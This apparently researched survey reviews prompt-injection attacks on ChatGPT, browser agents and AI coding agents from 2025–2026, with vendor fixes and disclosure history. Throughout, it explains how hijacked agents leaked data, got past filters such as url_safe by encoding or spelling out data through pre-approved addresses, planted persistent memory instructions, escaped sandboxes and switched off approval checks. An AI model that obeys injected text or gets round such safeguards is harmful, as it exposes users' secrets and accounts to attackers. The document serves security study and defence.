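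OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) stated that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or reach other apps on the computer. Users could also keep the agent logged out of their accounts. The post warned that the agent was still susceptible to prompt injection.

The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025) quoted the statement in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and tested Watch Mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. Willison tried it with GitHub and an online bank, and Atlas carried on in both cases when he switched to another application. This was a quick, informal check, and OpenAI may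 not have classed those sites as sensitive.

OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas, but the findings about it are still useful evidence about browser agents and how OpenAI responds to reports.

### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes an attack on Deep Research, the ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. The victim had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. The attacker sent an email about a staff restructuring, with instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and open a URL containing both. Opening the URL sent the data to the attacker's server, which could record it.

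Radware calls the attack zero-click because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything in it. The victim did have to ask Deep Research for a report on the day's emails, an ordinary use of the product. The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's computers, so an employer monitoring its staff's machines would not have seen it. Earlier attacks, such as Zenity's AgentFlayer, had leaked data through images that the user's browser loaded.

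The attack took several attempts to develop. The model refused Radware's first, direct requests as malicious. The researchers later found it fairly easy to get the model to treat the task as legitimate, but other restrictions still blocked suspicious web requests. They got past these by having the model encode the personal data before passing it to the browsing tool, so the tool received what looked like a harmless string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests.

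### Atlas in its first weeks

Two days after Atlas launched, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that experts feared attackers could make the browser's assistant act against its user. Two security firms soon published specific weaknesses.

LayerX found a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The method used an old web attack called cross-site request forgery. When a user who was logged in to ChatGPT clicked a link to a hostile page, the page sent ChatGPT a request that carried the user's login. ChatGPT would read the planted instructions the next time the user asked it something. In LayerX's demonstration, a user who asked for help with code received a script that would download more code from the attacker's server.

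This flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, and the planted notes carried over to other devices where the victim used the same account. LayerX considered Atlas users especially exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in and blocked few malicious pages in the firm's test. It stopped six of 103, or about 6%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. That test measured protection against phishing and other web attacks, so it doesn't show how well the agent resisted injected instructions. LayerX withheld the technical details of the memory attack, which protects users but makes the finding hard to check.

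The other weakness was in the address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, showed that Atlas treated a malformed address as a request from the user and followed any instructions in it. The victim had to paste or click the fake address. In the demonstration, the agent opened a website the researchers had chosen. Jordà also suggests that such an address could make the agent delete files from Google Drive, but doesn't demonstrate it.

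LayerX reported another attack to OpenAI and five other vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. A web page presented data theft as a step in a game, and the agent copied out sensitive information such as saved passwords to complete it. According to Android Authority, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas.

### Tenable's seven findings

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, tested a more cautiously designed part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT reads web pages through a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. This model can't see the user's memories or earlier conversation, so an attacker who hijacks it should find nothing private to steal.

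Tenable got around the separation by using SearchGPT's answer to attack ChatGPT. The researchers placed instructions in a comment on a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT read the comment and ended its summary with new instructions. ChatGPT treated these as part of its own conversation and followed them when the user sent another message. A display bug let the researchers hide the instructions from the user.

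To get the stolen data out, Tenable had to bypass url_safe, a check OpenAI used to remove suspicious links and images from ChatGPT's answers. The check always approved addresses on bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to other websites. An attacker can't add new data to these fixed addresses, so Tenable created one for each letter and had ChatGPT spell out the private information by displaying them in order.

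Two of the other findings were ways to get hostile instructions into ChatGPT. In one, Tenable built a website about an obscure subject and showed the injected text only to OpenAI's systems. A user who asked ChatGPT about that subject received a manipulated answer without visiting the site or clicking anything. In the other, a link to ChatGPT's own website contained a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the user clicked it.

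Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o, an older model, and then demonstrated several of the attacks on GPT-5, including the blog comment attack and the search attack. It used only GPT-4o to demonstrate a lasting attack through memory.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI responded to attacks like ShadowLeak by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, got around this restriction with the same idea Tenable had used against url_safe. The attacker's email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. Radware had reported the method to OpenAI in September 2025, before Tenable published its own version.

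This is a slow way to steal a long document, but it is enough for a name or a password. As in ShadowLeak, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail.

Radware also made the attack persist. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector there, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware wrote a file that planted a rule in ChatGPT's memory when the victim shared it. Under this rule, ChatGPT was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering any message.

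In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, whose server emailed the same attack to each address. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

### Later cases in 2026

Researchers at the University of Washington studied whether browser agents follow the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. The rule applies even when one site is embedded in another, such as an advertisement on a webmail page. An agent that can read the whole page may carry data from one site to the other.

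The team demonstrated a working attack on Atlas. In the kind of attack they describe, a user asks for a summary of a safe page that has a hostile site embedded in it. Hidden text on the hostile site tells the agent to enter its summary in a form, which then submits itself. OpenAI declined the team's report. The team sees no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They modified an open-source browser to enforce the policy and report that the agent remained useful and was only slightly slower.

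Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, describes a less intrusive attack that is easy to deliver. The researchers added instructions to ordinary web pages and asked ChatGPT to summarise the pages. ChatGPT wrote a normal summary, then added a fake security alert containing the attacker's link or a QR code. The alert could harm only victims who clicked the link or scanned the code, but ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server automatically, which revealed the victim's IP address and when they had read the summary.

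The most serious finding of 2026 concerned Workspace Agents, which companies can build in ChatGPT by describing what they want. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* shows that one click on a link to ChatGPT's website could create an agent under the attacker's control. The agent builder automatically submitted a prompt contained in the link. Tenable had reported the same behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT seven months earlier.

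The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. The builder attached the existing connections, so no new consent screen appeared. It then switched the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask", published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent looked in the victim's inbox for the attacker's emails, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that an attacker could use such an agent to collect login details and send phishing messages within the company.

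AgentForger is a borderline case of prompt injection because the builder received the attacker's text as though the user had typed it. Even a model that perfectly distinguished users from strangers would have complied. The more general problem is that the builder could switch off the agent's approval requirements, and confirmation before an action gives little protection if an attacker's prompt can remove it.

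### How the attacks fit together

The thefts of data mostly follow the same steps:

1. The user gives ChatGPT access to something private, such as a mailbox.
2. The attacker places text where ChatGPT will read it, such as an email or a blog comment.
3. The user makes an ordinary request, and ChatGPT reads the attacker's text while it has access to the private data.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions and collects the data.
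5. ChatGPT sends the data out by opening a link, loading an image, filling in a form or sending an email.

All three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta" are present here in one session. Removing any of them would prevent the theft, but an assistant that can't read mail, browse the web or send anything is much less useful. Memory makes it harder to keep the conditions in separate sessions, because it can carry an attacker's instructions from a session without private data into one that has it. Other kinds of harm need fewer conditions. The fake alerts in ChatGPhish didn't require access to private data, and the bad medical advice didn't require a way to send data out.

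### Which fixes held

| Finding | What the victim had to do | When the finder told OpenAI | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Ask Deep Research about email | 18 June 2025 | Fixed it in early August |
| ZombieAgent | Ask ChatGPT to use Gmail, or share a hostile file | 26 September 2025 | Fixed it on 16 December |
| LayerX's memory attack | Click a link, then use ChatGPT | October 2025 | No fix date published |
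| Atlas address bar | Paste or click a fake address | No private report listed; published 24 October 2025, the day of discovery | No fix date published |
| Tenable's findings | Ask a question, request a summary or click a link | Before November 2025 | Fixed some of them |
| Same-origin attack on Atlas | Ask for a summary of a page | By April 2026 | Declined the report |
| ChatGPhish | Ask for a summary; click or scan for the phishing attack | 29 April 2026 | Could not reproduce the first report; marked the second not applicable, then a duplicate |
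| AgentForger | Click a link | 4 June 2026 | Fixed it on 8 June |

Some of OpenAI's fixes closed a channel that an attack had used. The ban on altering web addresses stopped the original form of ShadowLeak but not ZombieAgent. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI then limited which links from emails the agent may open. This restriction is stronger because it applies even if the address contains no stolen data. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed AgentForger by removing the part of the link that carried the prompt. That change was simple, which may explain why it took four days while the ZombieAgent fix took 81.

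OpenAI also trains its models to resist injections. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated adaptive attacker that the company built for this purpose. Unlike an outsider, the attacker can see the browser agent's full reasoning in a simulation before it makes its final attempt. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users by December 2025. The company said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

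OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The University of Washington team's attack doesn't show this either, because the university's announcement doesn't specify which version of Atlas they attacked. Outsiders can more easily check whether a channel has been closed, by repeating the old attack and seeing whether the data still gets out. Closing a channel also protects users when the model has been fooled, but only until someone finds another channel.

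By March 2026 OpenAI was giving more weight to this second line of defence. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some callers will inevitably deceive the worker, so the employer limits the refunds the worker can give. According to the post, filters placed in front of an agent usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

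It describes a protection called Safe Url, which, judging by its name, may be related to the check that Tenable bypassed. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. The character-by-character attacks are hard for any such check to catch, because each address reveals almost nothing on its own.

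### OpenAI's figure for ShadowLeak

The same post says how often an outsider's attack worked, a figure vendors rarely publish. OpenAI reprints much of an email that external researchers reported in 2025 and states that "in testing, it worked 50% of the time" when the user made a particular request. OpenAI doesn't name Radware, but the email and the request match those in the ShadowLeak report almost word for word.

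Radware had reported 100%. The two figures may come from different versions of the attack, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version a day after its first report and published only one of several versions that worked. They may also come from different versions of ChatGPT, or from a small number of tests. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Neither company says how many tests it ran, so the figures can't be reconciled.

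The difference hardly matters to users, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. The 50% figure is more useful as OpenAI's confirmation that the attack was real and fairly reliable, which Radware's report alone could not provide.

The 50%, though, is for a single finished attack, like Rehberger's 80% against Claude Code, and none of the other cases shows what share of all attacks on ChatGPT succeed. Researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely count the ones that don't. Radware did describe its early failures, which lends some support to OpenAI's statement that most of the data theft attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. OpenAI doesn't say how many such attempts there were.

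Only OpenAI can see how often attackers try these methods on real users. Fadilpašić reports that the company found no sign that anyone had abused the AgentForger flaw, but the people who reported the other flaws don't say whether criminals used them before the fixes. Outsiders also can't measure the old weaknesses now, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and replaces the vulnerable version when it fixes a flaw.

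## What did outsiders find in AI coding agents and code editors?

In 2026, outside researchers found serious flaws in all the best-known coding agents, even though coding had the lowest attack success rate of the three settings in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Many of the flaws were in the software around the model, such as permissions and approval prompts, which tests of the model alone don't cover.

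A coding agent reads and changes a software project for its user. Cursor and GitHub Copilot work inside a code editor, while Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex can run from a command line. Much of what these agents read comes from strangers: downloaded code, package documentation, issues (bug reports and requests, which anyone can post on a public project) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The agents can also run commands, often on a machine that holds passwords and access keys. An attacker who hijacks one may be able to do almost anything its user can do on that computer.

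### Content that changes the agent's settings

A coding agent usually has permission to edit the files in a project. Some of those files control what the agent or another program does next, so an injection that changes one can take effect later, with more privileges than the agent had.

Before version 2.5, Cursor had a flaw that let an injected instruction make its agent write to the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. Git runs certain scripts automatically, so it would later run the attacker's script outside Cursor's sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent's commands. The user didn't have to approve anything.

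Elad Meged of Novee Security found a similar problem by attacking Codex in OpenAI's own code repository, where it worked in two passes that shared a workspace. In the first pass, an attacker could add instructions to AGENTS.md, which holds Codex's standing instructions for a project. The second pass, which had more privileges, trusted that file. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that OpenAI then split the workflow into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026) notes in *Black Hat 2026* that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

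### Actions approved in advance

An agent that asked permission for every step would be tiresome to use, so vendors let it take some actions without asking. Meged found three ways to abuse this in the version of Claude Code that runs on GitHub, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

Claude Code put each command through 23 security checks. They treated one part of a Git command as harmless text, but Git used it as the location of a program and ran that program. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the command line. Meged then extracted secrets with file-reading commands, which Claude Code still approved automatically.

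His last method used Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic had approved the site in advance, so Claude Code could fetch any page on it without asking the user, including pages an attacker had created. Because Hugging Face publishes download counts, a hijacked agent could encode stolen data in the pattern of files it fetched, and the attacker could read the data from the counts. The character-by-character attacks on ChatGPT leaked data in much the same way.

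MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of this flaw in the public CVE catalogue, rates it 6.0 out of 10, or medium. The security firm Wiz lists it as 9.1, or critical, in its own *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). The two scores use different versions of the same scoring system, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither score measures how often attackers use the flaw, and a US government assessment in the official record lists no known exploitation.

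Web pages that a coding tool displays can also cause leaks. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports on flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious page could steal credentials, read local files and get an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

### Poisoned tools

Coding agents often use outside tools, such as a database or a bug tracker, and the model reads a description of each tool to learn what it does. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in that description, so they can influence the agent before it has used the tool. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) includes tool poisoning in a catalogue of 42 attack techniques drawn from 78 studies.

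A genuine tool can also deliver an attack if it passes on text from strangers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the firm Tenet Security could trick coding agents into running arbitrary code by using fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. In the title of its own account, which the AI Now Institute cites, Tenet claims that one fake report hijacked the agent of a $250 billion company and that more than 100 others followed. Checking the tool's description would not have prevented this attack, because the hostile text was in the tool's results.

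### Comment and Control

Many companies run coding agents in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, build and publish software. These jobs often have access to secrets, and on GitHub a stranger can sometimes start one by posting an issue or a comment. Usually nobody watches the agent as it works.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack on AI coding agents called "Comment and Control". The attacker puts instructions in a pull request, an issue or a comment. The agent reads them as part of its job, collects the secrets it can reach and posts them on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them.

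The attack worked on three products, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, published stolen credentials as one of its findings. Gemini CLI Action revealed a complete access key. Against GitHub Copilot Agent, the researchers used a comment hidden from human readers and got past three protections, including a network firewall.

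In a post that ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan explains why the Claude product was so exposed. The product inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent all the job's environment variables, where such jobs usually keep their secrets. A tool that only has to read and comment on code doesn't need most of this access.

The Copilot version of the attack works only if someone on the project assigns the attacker's issue to Copilot. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub also withholds secrets by default from jobs started by pull requests from forks, the copies of a project in which outsiders normally work. This default doesn't cover comments on issues, which the researchers used against Gemini.

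All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, paid the researchers $100 and blocked one command used in the attack. Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt, but left its tools unchanged. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan says the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

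According to securityv0 (2026), the three flaws received no CVE numbers because the vendors treated them as product bugs. A company that relies on the public CVE catalogue to track flaws in its software would therefore have missed them.

Google made a more thorough change after Meged and another researcher, Devansh Batham, reported a different flaw in Gemini CLI. When the tool ran in a pipeline, a malicious settings file in the project could make it run an attacker's code on the host machine before the sandbox started. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a project when no person is present, and tightened its list of approved tools.

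| Finding | Finder | Number and severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: agent could change Git's settings | Daniel Teixeira | CVE-2026-26268; 8.0 or 9.9, depending on the database | Version 2.5, by 13 February 2026 |
| Codex: agent could change its instructions file | Elad Meged | No number reported | Separate jobs, by August 2026 |
| Claude Code: leak through an approved website | Elad Meged | CVE-2026-54316; 6.0 or 9.1 | Version 2.1.163, on 17 June 2026 |
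| Gemini CLI: code ran before the sandbox started | Elad Meged and Devansh Batham | CVE-2026-12537; 10.0 | Version 0.39.1; advisory on 24 April 2026 |
| Comment and Control: three agents leaked secrets | Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong | No number; Anthropic rated its flaw critical | Limited changes by Anthropic and Google |

The two scores for the Cursor flaw come from *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and *PT-2026-8013* (2026), by Positive Technologies. The advisory date for Gemini CLI comes from OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Two disclosure campaigns, the Month of AI Bugs and IDEsaster, reported similar flaws in many more products.

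### Why a low success rate doesn't rule out serious flaws

Only 2.51% of the Arena's attacks on coding agents succeeded. Some vendors report lower rates, such as Anthropic's 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. However, a stronger automated attacker later succeeded far more often against newer Claude models.

These figures are compatible with the flaws above. The Arena checked what a model did in simulated coding sessions, so it could not reveal that a particular editor showed the user the wrong file name or that a pipeline gave the agent secrets it didn't need.

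For many attacks, the chance of harm is roughly the chance that the model attempts a harmful action multiplied by the chance that the surrounding software allows it. If a model attempts a harmful action in 2.5% of attacks and a sandbox stops nine out of ten of those actions, the attacker succeeds 0.25% of the time. A flaw that lets every action through the sandbox raises the attacker's success rate to 2.5%, even though the model attempts harmful actions no more often than before.

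Sometimes the model's resistance to prompt injection makes little difference. In the Gemini CLI case, a settings file caused the attacker's code to run before the sandbox started. In other cases, the agent only has to do something that looks routine, such as fetching a page from an approved website. By contrast, the harmful actions in the Arena were always clearly against the user's interests, so a well-trained model should be more likely to refuse them.

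Tests of complete coding agents have found higher attack success rates. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in 20 real software projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four ordinary tasks to do in them. They ran each task about 480 times. An attack succeeded if a secret on the machine reached the researchers' test server.

| What the user asked Codex to do | Attack success rate |
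|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The malicious code was in files the agent had good reason to run. When a user asks the agent to run the tests, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to do anything else. A human developer who ran the same tests without reading them would also lose the secret. The 45.5% is therefore not a prompt injection rate in the usual sense, but it may be closer to what worries someone who downloads an unfamiliar project.

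Zhu and colleagues also gave Codex security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. Codex then warned the user more often, but the attack success rate didn't clearly fall, partly because the warning often came after the code had run. In a smaller comparison, Codex had higher attack success rates than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Running the tests was the riskiest task for every agent.

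*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports even higher success rates, between 41% and 84%, for attacks on Cursor and Copilot. However, it tested versions from mid-2025, with models that are now several generations old.

### How well do the defences work?

Dziemian and colleagues argue that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. Coding products already have several kinds of defence outside the model, and outsiders have got past each of them.

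A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whatever the model decides. This makes it valuable against new attacks, but the sandbox itself can have flaws. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), from the security firm Cato, describes two ways an injection could break out of Cursor's sandbox, both rated 9.8. One exploited Cursor's rule that commands could write to their working folder, which the agent could choose. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*, a hijacked agent could pick a sensitive folder and overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox. Later commands would then run without restrictions.

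Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, which came out on 2 April 2026 according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026).

A sandbox can also fail when a program outside it trusts a file that the agent wrote inside it, as Git did in the earlier Cursor flaw. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers research on the same weakness in several leading agents. Developers can fix each of these escape routes once they know about it, and a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw still stops attackers who haven't found it either. The evidence therefore supports using sandboxes, but not assuming that they will stop every attack.

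An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes the action accurately. Wiz's *GhostApproval* tested six coding assistants with a project containing a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file. The link had a harmless name but led to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the one that controls who can log in to the computer. The project's documentation contained an instruction for the agent to edit the harmless-looking file. All six assistants were vulnerable in some form.

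| Product | What the user could do | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Undo the change after the agent had made it | Fixed on 27 May; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | Approve or refuse, but the prompt showed the harmless name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | Approve or refuse, but the prompt showed the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | Approve or refuse, but the prompt showed the harmless name | Fixed on 22 May |
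| Augment | Nothing, because there was no prompt | Acknowledged the report |
| Windsurf | Accept or reject the change after the agent had made it | Acknowledged the report |

The Cursor flaw in this table is also one of the two that Cato reported, so it should count only once. In Claude Code, the model identified the sensitive file in its reasoning, but the prompt shown to the user left this out, an omission that better injection training would not have fixed.

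Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because the user had chosen to trust the project and then approved the edit. It later said it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted the report. But Wiz says it tested version 2.1.42, which should have included the warning, and neither company explains the discrepancy. Wiz does say versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Wiz belongs to Google, one of the vendors it tested.

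An accurate prompt still depends on the user's attention, and the human reviewers in Anthropic's own study missed most of the dangerous commands.

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of most approval prompts, is now the default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings file can't turn it on, so a malicious project can't loosen the agent's permissions that way.

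*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, describes the classifier as blocking actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. Auto mode blocked some actions when the researchers put the instruction to take them in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's instructions, but it allowed every action they tried when the instruction was in the user's message. Allowing an action is reasonable if the user really asked for it, but the result suggests that the classifier would offer little protection when a product mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, as ChatGPT's agent builder did.

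The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the rapid adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, got Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review, its equivalent, to run hostile code while checking a project for security problems. The institute developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The institute says the attack succeeded numerous times but gives no success rate. It did not test Opus 5, the model that produced Anthropic's zero result. Rehberger's attack worked on Opus 5 in auto mode, but neither test measured how many ordinary attacks the classifiers stop.

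## What did disclosure campaigns across many assistants show?

Between August 2025 and August 2026, researchers ran four large campaigns against AI assistants, coding agents and browsers. They found serious flaws in products from nearly every major vendor, often by using the same method on several products. The vendors' responses differed more than the flaws did. For example, Perplexity changed its browser's code to block a dangerous action, while Anthropic closed a report of a similar attack without a fix.

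In a campaign, one person or team tests many vendors' products with related methods and publishes the results together or on a schedule. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. These were unrelated discoveries rather than a campaign, and nobody can use them to compare vendors because the methods differed.

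### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Ninety days is a common deadline, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Many vendors receive reports through a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose staff sort them, rate their severity and close duplicates.

A researcher who gets no answer from a vendor can't make it act. Waiting leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, while publishing warns users but also informs attackers. The disclosure deadline prevents a vendor from delaying publication forever by staying silent. Some researchers compromise by publishing the finding without technical details, as LayerX did with its attack on ChatGPT's memory.

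### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who later broke Claude Code's auto mode, published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, in August 2025. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists flaws in 15 named products, most of which are coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer.

Several flaws recurred across vendors. Jules, Amp Code, Amazon Q and Windsurf all followed instructions in text that people can't see. Claude Code and Amazon Q could leak secrets through DNS, the system for looking up website addresses, because an agent can put stolen data into the name it looks up. In seven products, an injection could let an attacker run commands or control the agent remotely. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) called these classic prompt injection problems and found it horrifying that they were still so widespread after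 almost three years of discussion.

Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to the vendors. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped answering. Some flaws were still open when the series began. He also complained that some vendors kept adding risky features while seeming unsure how to deal with the existing problems.

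One of his aims was to expose unresponsive vendors, but he didn't group the vendors by how they responded in either his announcement or his closing list. Two titles on the list describe Amp Code's flaws as fixed, and two others include CVE numbers, one for Claude Code and one for GitHub Copilot.

### AgentFlayer

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented its AgentFlayer attacks at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2025. Zenity (2025) announced that it had compromised ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and Cursor without any action by the user.

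According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the ChatGPT attack exploited connectors and required only the victim's email address. The attacker could hide instructions in a file. When ChatGPT read them, it took private data from the victim's connected Google Drive and leaked it through images. The attack could also plant false memories in ChatGPT that would affect later conversations.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* summarises the results for the other products. Copilot Studio agents leaked entire customer databases, and Salesforce Einstein redirected all customer communications to an address the attacker controlled. Malicious emails and calendar invitations turned Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot against their own users, whom the assistants manipulated while leaking their conversations. The attack on Cursor involved Jira, a service that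 tracks software work.

The products therefore shared a weakness, because each had access to something private while reading material that an outsider could write. *Pwn the Enterprise*, an account of the talk, also distinguishes soft boundaries from hard ones. A soft boundary depends on a model's judgement, as when a classifier checks for suspicious text. A hard boundary is a limit in the product's code that applies regardless of the model's output.

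OpenAI fully patched the ChatGPT flaw only after Zenity reported it, according to The Jerusalem Post. The patch didn't end this kind of attack. That September, Radware reported a new way to steal data from ChatGPT users' connected mailboxes.

### IDEsaster

Ari Marzouk spent six months testing AI code editors and published his results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster (IDE stands for integrated development environment). He found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which received CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds Gemini CLI and Claude Code to the list and reports that every product he tested was vulnerable.

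In these attacks, a prompt injection made the agent do something it was allowed to do, such as changing a file, and an older, ordinary feature of the editor then leaked data or ran the attacker's code. The designers of those features had assumed a human would use them. The Cursor flaw involving Git's settings followed the same pattern.

Marzouk was most surprised that several of his attack chains worked on every editor he tested. Shared code probably explains part of this. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code, and Copilot, Cline and Roo Code run inside it as extensions, so a weakness in one VS Code feature can appear in all six. The 30 vulnerabilities are therefore not 30 independent failures by vendors. But a researcher who tested only Cursor could easily have blamed Cursor for a problem its rivals had too.

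A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show whether the vendor has fixed it. Amazon also published its own security advisories. The totals from different campaigns can't be added together, because Rehberger and Marzouk both found flaws in Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot, Cline and Claude Code within a few months of each other, and some may be the same.

### PleaseFix

The main campaign of 2026 was Zenity's PleaseFix, which targeted browsers with built-in AI agents. On 3 March, Zenity (2026) announced the first attacks, on Perplexity's Comet. At Black Hat in August, it presented attacks on five browser agents. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises these attacks.

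| Browser agent | What the hijacked agent did in Zenity's demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked Gmail, shared the user's Google Drive, and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | Leaked local files, took over a 1Password account, and gave the attacker control of the computer |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, placed an Amazon order, and gave the attacker access to private source code |
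| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and gave the attacker control of the computer |
| Copilot in Edge | Leaked the user's whole browsing history, and corrupted a database |

Zenity calls its main technique "intent collision". The agent reads the attacker's text while working on the user's request and merges the two into one plan. For example, if a user asks Comet to accept a meeting, the text in the invitation can make reading local files look like a step in accepting it.

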